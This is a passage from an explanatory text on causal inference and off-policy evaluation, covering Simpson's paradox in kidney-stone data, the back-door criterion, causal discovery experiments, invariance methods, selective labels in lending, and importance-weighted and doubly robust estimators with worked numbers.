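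With x for the treatment, y for success and z for stone size, the two probabilities are

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)
P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) · P(y | x, z)

where the sums run over both stone sizes. The success rates P(y | x, z) are the same in both formulas, and only the weights differ. P(y | x) weights them by the mix of stones among the patients who got treatment x. P(y | do(x)) uses the mix among all 700 patients, of whom 357 (51%) had small stones:

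A: 0.51 · 0.931 + 0.49 · 0.730 = 0.833
B: 0.51 · 0.867 + 0.49 · 0.688 = 0.779

If every patient had open surgery, treatment would succeed for about 83% of them, compared with about 78% if every patient had the keyhole operation. In the raw totals, the success rates are roughly reversed, at about 78% for open surgery and 83% for the keyhole operation.

The second formula is a case of a general rule. A causal graph splits the probability of a whole record into a product of each variable's probability given its direct causes, here P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z). Intervening on a variable deletes its factor, in this case P(x | z). *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) applies the rule to a farmer who wants to know how slippery a lawn sprinkler makes the pavement. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain. In observed data, the days when the sprinkler ran come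 mostly from the seasons in which people use sprinklers. If the farmer instead switches it on regardless of season, the factor that links the sprinkler to the season drops out.

The adjusted gap between A and B is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points, so 700 patients are too few to establish that A is better. A larger sample would reduce the margin but would not determine whether to adjust for stone size. The choice of treatment also depends on cost. Charig and colleagues put the cost of open surgery at £3,500 and of the keyhole operation at £1,861, a difference of roughly £30,000 for each additional success.

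### The same table with another graph

Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the columns now mean "low blood pressure after treatment" and "high blood pressure after treatment", and a coin flip decided which drug each patient got. Drug B lowered blood pressure in 270 of 350 patients, compared with only 87 for drug A, and patients with low blood pressure recover more often. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would ignore the main way drug B helps. The totals now give the correct comparison, and B is better, with a recovery rate of 83% against 78% for A.

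The back-door criterion determines which variables to adjust for. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced it, applies it to tables like this one in a short paper, Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*. A path between treatment and outcome is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Paths that follow the arrows from treatment to outcome carry the effect. Paths that start with an arrow into the treatment are back doors, and they carry spurious correlation. A set of variables is enough to adjust for if

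- it contains nothing that the treatment influences, and
- it blocks every back-door path.

Stone size passes both tests because it precedes the treatment and adjusting for it blocks the path treatment ← size → outcome. Blood pressure fails the first test because it does not precede the treatment.

It is tempting to conclude that one should adjust for everything recorded before treatment. Pearl shows that this can go wrong as well. Suppose worried patients tend to ask for surgery and also tend to get an early scan. Patients with severe disease also tend to get an early scan, and they do badly afterwards, but severity has no influence on who gets surgery. The path is

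surgery ← worry → scan ← severity → outcome

The scan is a collider because two arrows meet at it, and a collider blocks a path unless someone adjusts for it. Among patients who had an early scan, those who were not worried probably had it because they were severely ill. Comparing surgery with no surgery within that group therefore makes surgery look better than it is, although the comparison over all patients was valid. Pearl also builds a graph with five extra variables in which adjusting for one more variable at a time switches the correct answer back and forth.

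He argues that the reversal seems impossible because people read the table causally. A theorem supports this intuition: an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. This condition holds for subgroups based on kidney stone size, because the stone is already there when the treatment is chosen. It can fail for subgroups based on blood pressure measured after a drug is taken, because the drug can change blood pressure. *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (Hernán, Clayton and Keiding, 2011) likewise finds that the paradox disappears once the analysis uses knowledge of the subject.

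### Why more records do not reveal the graph

The causal graph cannot always be learned from observed data. Suppose that, in a very large set of records, 40% of patients took a drug and recovered, 10% took it and did not recover, 10% recovered without it, and 40% neither took it nor recovered. In one model, the drug causes recovery. Half the patients take it, and it raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 80%. In another model, recovery affects whether patients take the drug. Half the patients recover regardless of the drug, and those who are recovering are more likely to keep taking it (80% against 20%). Both models reproduce all four percentages exactly, but if a doctor gives everyone the drug, 80% will recover under the first model and only 50% under the second. A hidden common cause could also produce the same percentages.

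*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) notes that two kinds of data are notorious for this problem: variables with a few discrete values, like these, and linear relationships with normally distributed noise.

Observed data can reveal slightly more about cause and effect with three variables than with two. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z all imply that X and Z are correlated in general but independent among cases with the same Y. These graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences. The collider X → Y ← Z instead implies that X and Z are independent in general but dependent among cases with the same Y. Observed data can therefore distinguish the collider from the other three graphs, but not those three from one another. This requires that there are no hidden common causes and that every independence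 in the data comes from the graph, not from two effects that happen to cancel.

According to *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012), observation alone can distinguish these three graphs under the extra assumptions that the relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. For example, suppose Y is the sum of X and some noise, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When Y is close to 2, X must be close to 1, but when Y is 1, X could be anything between 0 and 1. An equation that computes X from Y would therefore need noise whose spread depends on Y, which the model does not allow. If both were normally distributed instead, the spread would be the same for every Y, and both directions would fit. Knowing which variable came first also helps, as it often does in medicine.

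### What an estimate from observed data assumes

Suppose the clinic knows enough about the graph to choose which variables to adjust for. Estimates made this way rely on assumptions that Im and Cho list, given below with their standard definitions.

- Exchangeability: among patients with the same recorded features, which treatment a patient got is unrelated to how that patient would have done on either one.
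- Positivity: every type of patient has some chance of getting each treatment. This is the coverage condition again.
- Consistency: the outcome on record for a patient who got A is the outcome that setting the treatment to A would produce. That requires A to be one well-defined thing. In the kidney study, "open surgery" covered several procedures carried out between 1972 and 1985.
- No interference: one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. Vaccination violates this, since it also protects the neighbours. So do ad auctions, because several advertisers compete in each one.

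Positivity is the easiest to check, by looking for empty cells in the table. Exchangeability is the hardest, because it depends on variables that nobody recorded. For the kidney stones, the post on Bottou's website suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of treatment and the result. There is no way to know whether taking this into account would reverse the ranking again.

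Satisfying one of these two assumptions can also make the other harder to satisfy. Im and Cho point out that recording more features makes it less likely that a confounder is missing but leaves fewer comparable patients. Twenty yes-or-no features divide patients into about a million types, so most of the 700 kidney patients would have no counterpart on the other treatment. A statistical model can fill these gaps, which Im and Cho consider reasonable between well-covered cases but much riskier beyond them.

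The Bing paper shows how an unrecorded confounder can mislead the designers of a learning system. In a sample of about 4,000 result pages, users clicked on the second ad more often when the system predicted many clicks for the top ad (7.5% against 6.2%). The paper then splits the pages into two groups by the clicks predicted for the second ad. Within each group, users clicked on the second ad less often when the top ad's prediction was high (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). The likely confounder is the user's intention, since people who intend to buy something click more on ads in general. Nobody records intentions, and the predicted clicks for the second ad are only a rough substitute. If the split figures are right, adding the top ad's score to the click model would probably make its predictions more accurate. It would also lower the scores of second ads on shopping pages and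 push some of them into the sidebar, which would probably lose money.

### What randomisation does to the graph

If the clinic assigns treatment by coin flip, the equation for treatment contains only the coin flip. This removes the arrows into treatment from stone size, surgical experience, income and every other influence, including those nobody has thought of. Apart from chance differences, both groups then have the same mix of stones, so P(z | x) = P(z) and the formulas for P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) give the same result. The clinic can therefore estimate the treatment's effect by comparing outcomes in the two groups.

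Im and Cho stress that the coin does not have to be fair, as long as its odds do not depend on the patient. The odds can depend on the patient if the clinic records the factors that set them and the analysis adjusts for those factors. For example, a trial could give open surgery to 80% of patients with large stones and 30% of the rest, then adjust for stone size.

Randomisation removes confounding but leaves other problems. Patients in the control group may drop out more often because they notice no progress, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable. One patient's treatment can still affect another's outcome. Trials are also slow. The Bing paper estimates that a typical experiment takes a couple of months, after engineers have fully built the change they want to test. In medicine, doctors may refuse to assign treatments at random. Im and Cho describe a compromise in which treatment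 is randomised for, say, one patient in ten, and the doctor chooses for the rest. The randomised tenth gives an unbiased estimate of the effect, but reaching the precision of a fully randomised trial takes ten times as many patients.

### Choosing which variables to randomise

In some problems the goal is to learn the causal graph itself. For example, a biologist may want to know which genes regulate which others, and can suppress several genes at once. The biologist then has to choose which experiments to run and in what order.

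Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, a paper first presented in 2005, count how many experiments this takes for N variables. They assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and enough data in each experiment to detect every dependence without error. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case no strategy needs fewer. If it can randomise any number at once, the figure falls to

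⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

The argument is about pairs of variables, such as V and W. Randomising V but not W shows whether V directly influences W. If it does not, W may still influence V, because randomising V removed any arrow from W. Observing both without randomising either shows whether they are directly connected, but not always in which direction. Randomising both shows nothing about their connection. So each pair needs either one experiment that randomises only one of the two variables and another that randomises neither, or two experiments, one randomising only V and the other only W.

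To arrange this for eight variables, the experimenter can give each one a different three-digit binary code, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so every pair has an experiment that randomises exactly one of its members. The variable coded 111 is randomised in all three experiments, so a fourth round, in which the experimenter only observes, is needed to complete the pairs that include it. With seven variables, the code 111 can go unused, and three experiments are enough.

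Practical limits on how many variables an experimenter can randomise at once raise the number of experiments needed. For 64 variables, the experimenter needs 7 experiments with no limit, 19 with a limit of eight, and 63 with a limit of one.

These are worst cases, and existing records can reduce the number of experiments needed, because observation already determines part of the graph. Eberhardt conjectured, and Alain Hauser and Peter Bühlmann later proved, that the number still needed after observation is log₂(n), rounded up, where n is the size of the largest group of variables that are all directly connected to one another. In the three equivalent graphs over X, Y and Z, the largest such group has two members, so one experiment is enough if it randomises the right variable.

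A learner can choose which variable to randomise by using expected information gain, as in active learning, with the causal graph as the unknown and the experiment's result as the answer. If the graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Randomising Y affects only Z in the first graph, only X in the second, and both in the third, so the result identifies the graph and the gain is the full 1.58 bits. Randomising X affects Y only in the first graph, so with probability 2/3 the learner is left with two candidates, and the expected gain is 0.92 bits.

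Eberhardt credits several groups with developing this approach around 2000 and notes that the calculation takes a very large amount of computation. It averages over every possible graph, with every possible strength of each arrow, and five variables alone allow 29,281 graphs. All of the proposed methods therefore approximate it. Rules based only on the shape of the graph, like the counting argument, need less computation and no prior probabilities, but they don't use what the learner already suspects.

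### Pearl's ladder

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie arrange causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung has questions of association, such as how likely recovery is among patients who took a drug. The middle rung has questions of intervention, such as what happens if a doctor gives everyone the drug. The top rung has counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

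Pearl claims that answering questions on one rung with data from a lower rung requires further assumptions, and he has argued that most machine learning remains on the lowest rung. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved a general version of the first claim in 2022. For almost every structural causal model, another model produces the same observations but gives different results under intervention. Even perfect trials have a similar limit. If half the patients survive with the drug and half survive without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may save half of them and kill the other half.

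The theorem applies to observations alone, whereas the kidney-stone calculation combined observed data with the graph to answer a question about interventions. "Observations" here means records in which nobody set the variables from outside. This is a narrower category than data the learner did not choose, which can include records of other people's interventions.

Many fixed datasets include interventions. A learner given the data from an old randomised trial did not choose the treatments, but it can still estimate P(y | do(x)) directly, because random assignment removed the influence of other variables on the treatment. Passive learning is therefore not limited to finding associations. What it can establish about cause and effect depends on how the actions were assigned and whether the learner knows this. If a dataset mixes trial records with records of ordinary practice and does not label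 them, estimates from the combined data are again open to confounding.

Sometimes chance or an administrative process randomises people without an experiment. During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted young men by a lottery of birthdays. Joshua Angrist used the lottery in 1990 to estimate how military service affected later earnings. Simply comparing veterans with other men cannot show this, because volunteers differ from men who don't enlist. Suppose, in round numbers, that a bad draw raised the share of men who served from 20% to 36% and lowered the whole group's average earnings by $400. If the draw affected earnings only through service, the entire loss fell on the 16% who served because of it, so service cost them 400 / 0.16 = $2,500 on average. Angrist estimated that white veterans earned about 15% less in the early 1980s than comparable men who had not served. This estimate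 applies only to men who served because of the lottery, and the draw may also have affected earnings in other ways, since some men may have stayed in college to avoid the draft.

### Learning from several environments

Records from different places can also help to identify a cause. In the drug example, 80% of patients who took the drug recovered, and 80% of those who recovered had taken it. Suppose a second hospital prescribes the drug to 90% of its patients instead of half, and differs in no other way. If the drug causes recovery, the recovery rates there will still be 80% with it and 20% without, but the share of recovered patients who took the drug will rise from 80% to 97%. If recovery caused patients to take the drug, the shares of recovered and unrecovered patients who took it would stay fixed instead. Comparing the two hospitals can therefore reveal the direction of cause, which records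 from one hospital could not, however many there were. This works only if the hospitals differ either in how often the cause occurs or in how the effect depends on it, but not both.

Invariant causal prediction, a method that Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016, uses this principle. It tests whether the outcome depends on each set of features in the same way in every environment, and keeps the features that appear in every set that passes. With high probability, every feature it keeps is a direct cause of the outcome, as long as no environment interferes with the outcome itself. If the environments are too similar, many sets pass and the method may keep nothing.

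In 2020, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related test based on how fast a model adapts to new data after an intervention. A model with the correct arrows should adapt fastest, because it needs to change only the mechanism that the intervention affected. Le Priol and colleagues examined this for a cause and an effect with K possible values each. When the intervention changes the cause, the correct model has K numbers to update and the reversed model has K² + K. For K = 20, that is 20 against 420. They also proved that the reversed model starts at least K times as far from its target, in squared distance. But when the intervention changes the effect, the reversed model can start closer. It consistently learned faster in one set of simulations of this kind, so adaptation speed is not a reliable sign of the causal direction.

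### How invariance methods compare with ordinary training

If causal relationships stay the same across environments, a model that relies on them should perform better under distribution shift. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz used this idea to develop invariant risk minimization, a training method for neural networks. It adds a penalty for each training environment to the usual average error. Each penalty measures how fast the error in that environment would change if the model's outputs were rescaled. The penalties are all zero when rescaling the outputs separately for each environment would not reduce the error in any of them.

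"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested the method it is named after on pictures of handwritten digits, which the model had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A random quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. The digits were also coloured so that colour matched the label in 90% of the pictures in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A model trained the ordinary way relied on colour and got 17% of the test pictures right, while one trained with invariant risk minimization got 67%.

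*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) then compared such methods with ordinary training on a broader benchmark, DomainBed. It contains seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches, or wildlife cameras in different places. Each model was trained on all but one of a collection's domains and tested on the one left out. With equal tuning, ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy, invariant risk minimization 65.4%, and the best method, which makes the network's internal features have similar statistics in every domain, 67.5%. Even on the coloured digits, invariant risk minimization had almost no advantage when the experimenters chose its settings using only the training domains, as a practitioner with no examples from the new domain would have to do.

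Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested the underlying idea more directly in 2024. For 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, they identified the features that plausibly cause the outcome. On every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to the causal ones, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to a new domain. These results do not contradict the theory, which concerns protection against arbitrarily large shifts. For example, a symptom does not cause a disease, but it predicts the disease in most hospitals. A model that leaves out the symptom loses useful information in exchange for protection against a change that may not happen.

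Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to misleading correlations. On these benchmarks, models that do better on the original data usually also do better on the shifted data, which suggests that the shift does not make any helpful correlation harmful. The benchmarks therefore cannot be used to test whether a method would help when a correlation does become harmful, as it does with the coloured digits. This argument weakens the evidence against invariance methods without providing evidence for them, and anyone choosing a method still has to judge which kind of shift to expect.

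## Judging a new decision rule from logged decisions

A bank, a clinic or a website that wants to replace its decision rule usually has a log of what the old rule did. Each entry contains a situation x, the action a that the old rule took, and the reward r that followed. The log does not show what rewards the other actions would have brought. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate the average reward that a new rule, or policy, would earn. In the simplest version, the contextual bandit, each case needs one decision, which does not affect later cases.

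### Loans the bank refused

A bank must lend to an applicant to find out whether they will repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that courts have the same problem. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, the defendant cannot miss the trial date, so the records do not show whether that person would have missed it if released.

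Suppose the bank tests a new credit score by checking its accuracy on past loans. These borrowers all passed the old rule, so the test leaves out the applicants on whom the two rules disagree most. The loan officers may also have known things that aren't in the records. For example, among self-employed applicants with low incomes, they might have lent only to the one in ten who brought a signed contract for future work, and 95% of those repaid. The contract is not in the data, so a model trained on these loans predicts a 95% repayment rate for all self-employed people with low incomes. It looks accurate on past loans, but if the bank lends to the whole group, nine in ten borrowers will have no contract. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the model has learned P(y | x, D = 1) instead of P(y | x), where D = 1 means that the human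 decided in favour.

The size of the error is usually unknown, because banks rarely lend at random. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data from a micro-lender in Spain that approved 1,967 applications at random. In that sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers the company had selected. They also ran a simulation in which they knew every applicant's outcome. The default rate among the loans a score would grant was 1.4% when they tested it on previously accepted applicants, but 21% when they tested it on a representative sample of applicants.

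### Weighting the log

Let b(a | x) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation x, and π(a | x) the probability under the new policy. The value of the new policy is

V(π) = Σ P(x) · π(a | x) · E[r | x, a]

where the sum runs over all situations and actions. Multiplying and dividing by b(a | x) gives

V(π) = Σ P(x) · b(a | x) · [π(a | x) / b(a | x)] · E[r | x, a]

P(x) · b(a | x) is the frequency with which x and a occur together in the log. The second sum is therefore the average logged reward after multiplying each one by π/b, and with n entries the estimate is

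V̂ = (1/n) · Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

This is called inverse propensity weighting. It is the same correction as importance weighting in active learning, but it uses the probability of the logged action (the propensity) instead of the probability of a query. For the kidney-stone records, with stone size as x, it gives a success rate of 83% for open surgery, the same as back-door adjustment.

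Suppose a website shows item B on a random tenth of visits and item A on the rest. In 1,000 visits, it shows B 100 times and gets 10 clicks on it. For the policy "always show B", the weight is 1/0.1 = 10 when the site showed B and 0 when it showed A, so the estimated click rate is (10 clicks · 10) / 1,000 visits = 0.10.

The estimate is imprecise. If the true click rate is 0.10, each visit contributes 10 with probability 0.01 (the site shows B and the visitor clicks) and 0 otherwise. The variance of one contribution is 10² · 0.01 − 0.10² = 0.99, and the standard error over 1,000 visits is √(0.99/1,000) ≈ 0.031. If the site had shown B half the time, each visit would contribute 2 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, the variance would be 0.19, and the standard error would be about 0.014. The site would need about 5,200 visits to get that precision while showing B on a tenth of them.

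Part of the error comes from chance variation in how often B appears. If the site showed B 120 times and got 12 clicks, the estimate would rise to 0.12 although B's click rate was still 10%. A common variant, self-normalised weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. Here that sum is 1,200, so the estimate is 120/1,200 = 0.10 again. This variant introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows.

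Coverage means that the old rule's probability of taking action a in case x, b(a | x), is above zero wherever the new rule's probability, π(a | x), is. A bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off has b(lend | x) = 0 for those applicants, so its log contains no loans to them that could be weighted. Companies that plan ahead therefore randomise some of their decisions. At Netflix, according to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), an exploration policy chooses which asset to show on some impressions, and the system records the exact probability of each choice at the time. The engineers use those records to compare new models with the current one without an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly splits users between two versions.

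### Adding a model of the outcome

The direct method avoids weights. It fits a model r̂(x, a) of the expected reward to the log, then averages the model's predictions for the actions the new policy would take:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a)

This estimate varies much less from one log to another. But the model was trained mostly on actions that the old policy preferred, and its predictions for other actions may be wrong. If it predicts a click rate of 0.06 for item B, the direct method returns 0.06 and does not use the ten logged clicks to correct it.

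The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, write it as

V̂ = (1/n) · Σ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + (π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b̂(aᵢ | xᵢ)) · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

where r̂(x, π) is the model's prediction averaged over the new policy's actions, and b̂ is the analyst's estimate of b. With the model's 0.06, the 100 showings of B should have brought 6 clicks but brought 10. The correction is 10 · (10 − 6) / 1,000 = 0.04, which moves the estimate from 0.06 to 0.10.

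Now suppose the analyst believes that the site showed B with probability 0.125 when it was really 0.1, so the weights are 8 instead of 10. Plain weighting gives 0.08. With a correct model, which predicts 0.10, the doubly robust estimate is still 0.10, because the differences between actual and predicted clicks sum to zero and no weight can change that. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the weighted differences add up to the model's average error, and the correction removes it. When both are wrong, the bias is the average, over the new policy's actions, of

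(1 − b/b̂) · (r̂ − r*)

where r* is the true expected reward. In the example that is 0.2 · (−0.04) = −0.008, so the estimate is 0.092. The errors multiply, so two moderate errors produce a small one. Two large errors can still produce a large one.

A good model also reduces the variance, though not always by much. With a perfect model for item B, the standard error falls only from 0.031 to 0.030, because nearly all the noise comes from whether individual visitors click. The gain is larger when x predicts individual rewards well. Dudík and colleagues compared the three estimators on nine classification datasets, which they turned into logs by picking a class at random for each example and recording only whether it was right. Because they had the full labels, they could calculate the true error rate of the classifier they were evaluating. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both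 unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator was more precise. The direct method, with a linear model, had a much larger bias.

The results on loan data were less favourable. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the share of bad loans a score would accept and compared the result with a sample of randomly approved applicants. The typical error was 3.6 percentage points when they ignored refused applicants, 3.2 with weighting and 11.7 with a version of the doubly robust estimator. They attribute the doubly robust estimator's error to the difficulty of predicting rewards from 2,409 features and to the changes they made because refused applicants have no observed reward. Their own method had an error of 1.3 points. It draws a random outcome for each refused applicant from the default probability assigned by an existing score, calculates the share of bad loans using all applicants, and averages over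 many draws. The method relies on these assumed probabilities, but in their simulations it still beat ignoring refused applicants when the probabilities were badly distorted.

### Comparisons with live tests

The most direct check on an off-policy estimate is to run the new policy. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) reports such a check on Yahoo's front page, where an algorithm picks one of about 20 news articles to feature. For some visits, the site picked the article at random. The paper's method, replay, goes through these visits in order and keeps those where the new algorithm would have picked the article the visitor saw. It discards about 19 in 20, but the visits it keeps have the same distribution as live visits. Replay also works for algorithms that learn as they go, because the algorithm updates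 only on the visits that replay keeps.

Unrecorded business rules, such as forcing an article onto the page for a while, affected the live click rates, so Li and colleagues divided each algorithm's replay estimate by its live click rate to check whether the ratio was the same across algorithms. For two simple algorithms over 16 days, the slope relating the two ratios was 1.019, where 1 would mean equal distortion. For a simple algorithm and a personalised one over 18 days, it was 1.113. They conclude that replay compares algorithms reliably. That seems right for large differences, but the second slope suggests that replay could misrank two algorithms whose click rates differ by less than about 10%.

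Improvements to a mature system are often much smaller than that. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (2025) reports a test on a system that chooses banner designs and picks one uniformly at random 5% of the time. Weighting predicted that a new policy would improve on the existing one by more than 1%. In the live test, policies trained this way gained between 0.5% and 1%. Another model, trained directly on the weighted rewards, was also confidently predicted to improve results on held-out data, but its live results did not match the prediction. The experimenters suspect small sequence effects, which a contextual bandit assumes do not exist.

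Airbnb can evaluate a search ranking on old logs in one to two hours, while an A/B test takes weeks. But Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, consider the offline results too inaccurate to decide which rankings to test. The weights are noisy, and the system is so complex that the probability of showing a given listing is hard to work out. The usual offline score also measures ranking quality, while the company cares about bookings. The team added a quick live step between offline evaluation and the A/B test. It merges the results of two rankings into one list and credits each booking to the ranking that supplied the listing. This takes about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test.

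Weighting can also reduce the number of visits a live test needs. When two policies would often take the same action, a visit served by one also provides evidence about the other. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses importance weights to share visits between the two arms of a test. The estimation error falls substantially when the policies are similar, and the method becomes the ordinary comparison of averages when they have no useful overlap.

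### Sequences of decisions

When the clinic makes several decisions per patient, the weight of a record is the probability of the whole sequence under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The factors for the patient's states cancel, which leaves only the treatment probabilities:

w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / b(a₀ | s₀)] · [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] · …

The clinic therefore does not need to know how patients respond to treatment. But the weights multiply across visits. Suppose clinicians chose between two drugs by coin flip at every visit, and the new policy always prescribes one particular drug in each state. A record counts only if it matches the new policy at every visit, and each match doubles its weight. After 10 visits, 1 record in 1,024 still counts, so a log of 10,000 patients has about ten usable records. After 20 visits, about one record in a million still counts.

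Smaller differences between the policies also accumulate over visits. If the new policy prescribes one drug with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, is (1.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.04 for one visit. It grows to 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 for 10 visits and about 50 for 100 visits. At 100 visits, 10,000 logged records give an estimate roughly as precise as 200 records collected under the new policy.

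The easiest improvement is to weight each reward separately. A treatment at the fifth visit cannot change the reward at the second, so the second reward is multiplied by only the first two ratios. In the coin-flip example, half the records contribute to the estimate of the first reward and a quarter to the second, but the tenth reward must still be multiplied by all ten ratios.

Clipping replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. This lowers variance but adds some bias (*Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, 2025). In the website example, a cap of 5 would halve the standard error to 0.016, but it would also halve the estimate to 0.05. The bias is smaller when only a few extreme weights exceed the cap.

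Fitted Q evaluation extends the direct method to sequences. It learns the value function of the new policy by repeated regression. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, it calculates the target

r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)

with the current Q, fits a new Q(s, a) to these targets, and repeats. The first round learns immediate rewards, the second learns two steps of reward, and so on. The estimate is the average Q over patients' starting states and the new policy's first treatments. There are no products of weights, but the targets use Q for treatments that the log may rarely contain in those states, and errors there spread backwards to earlier steps.

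State-density ratios replace the product over past visits with a single comparison of states. Each recorded step gets the weight

[d_π(s) / d_b(s)] · [π(a | s) / b(a | s)]

where d_π(s) and d_b(s) are the shares of patients in state s under the new and the old policy. Suppose the only states are "stable" and "relapsed". At the tenth visit, a stable patient is informative about treating stable patients whatever the first nine treatments were. If 80% of patients would be stable by then under the new policy and 60% were under the old one, a stable patient on the new policy's drug has a weight of (0.8/0.6) · 2 ≈ 2.7, instead of 1,024 or zero. The method has to estimate d_π, since nobody has run the new policy. It can do so by following the recorded transitions forward from one visit to the next. It fails if the state leaves out something that matters, such as an initial condition that determines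 whether a later treatment works.

### When the log omits a reason for the decision

On a website, software chooses the action from recorded features, so the log can contain everything that influenced the choice. A doctor choosing a treatment also sees how ill the patient looks, which may be an unrecorded confounder. If so, weights based on the recorded features are wrong, even if the log is very long.

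Sensitivity analysis asks how wrong the estimate could be if the hidden influence had a given strength. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a standard version, the marginal sensitivity model. It assumes that knowing the hidden variable u would change the odds of treatment by a factor of at most Γ:

1/Γ ≤ odds(a | x) / odds(a | x, u) ≤ Γ

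Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Suppose that, of 200 patients with the same recorded features, 100 got a drug and 60 of those recovered. The ordinary estimate uses a weight of 2 for each treated patient, so the estimated recovery rate if everyone took the drug is 120/200 = 60%. If Γ = 2, a patient's true chance of getting the drug could have been anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, so the true weight could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3. The weights must still add up to 200. The estimate is highest when the 40 treated patients who did not recover have a weight of 1.5 each, or 60 in total. That leaves 140 for those who recovered, which makes 140/200 = 70%. The estimate is lowest when the 60 who recovered have a weight of 1.5 each, which makes 90/200 = 45%.

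If a trial has shown that 40% of patients recover on the alternative treatment, the drug is better even in the worst case. If 50% recover on the alternative, the records are not enough to tell which treatment is better at this Γ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends not trusting the evaluation when the range is wide, unless further data resolve the confounding. The analyst cannot estimate Γ from the log and has to choose it from knowledge of how the decisions were made. A common guide is to leave out an important recorded feature and see how much the odds of treatment change.

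Selective labels raise the same difficulty. If a judge sees things in court that the file does not record, released defendants differ from detained defendants with identical files. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers, and only for certain loss functions. A single answer again requires exchangeability and positivity.

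Hess and colleagues also used such bounds to choose policies, picking the one with the best worst case. In simulations, they measured how much each chosen policy improved on random treatment. When hidden confounding was weak (Γ = 2), ordinary weighting did better than the worst-case method, with an improvement of 1.31 compared with 1.12. At Γ = 6, the improvement was 0.09 for weighting, 0.18 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.89 for the worst-case method. They gave the worst-case method the true Γ in these runs, but in another test, where the true Γ was 7, it beat the doubly robust estimator even when they set its Γ to 100.

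They then took data from a large randomised trial of aspirin and heparin for stroke and created a hidden confounder. They deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the records. The randomised data gave them an unbiased estimate of how well each policy performed. The worst-case method found the best policy overall with Γ set to 24, but did poorly when Γ was very small. Someone with only the confounded records would have had to choose Γ without seeing these estimates.

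## Copying recorded behaviour and correcting it by interaction

The simplest way to get a policy from logged decisions is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with the recorded states as inputs and the recorded actions as labels. When the actions come from a fixed list, such as the buttons of a game controller, training usually minimises the log loss

−Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

which is low when the policy gives high probabilities to the actions on record. When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, training usually minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded number.

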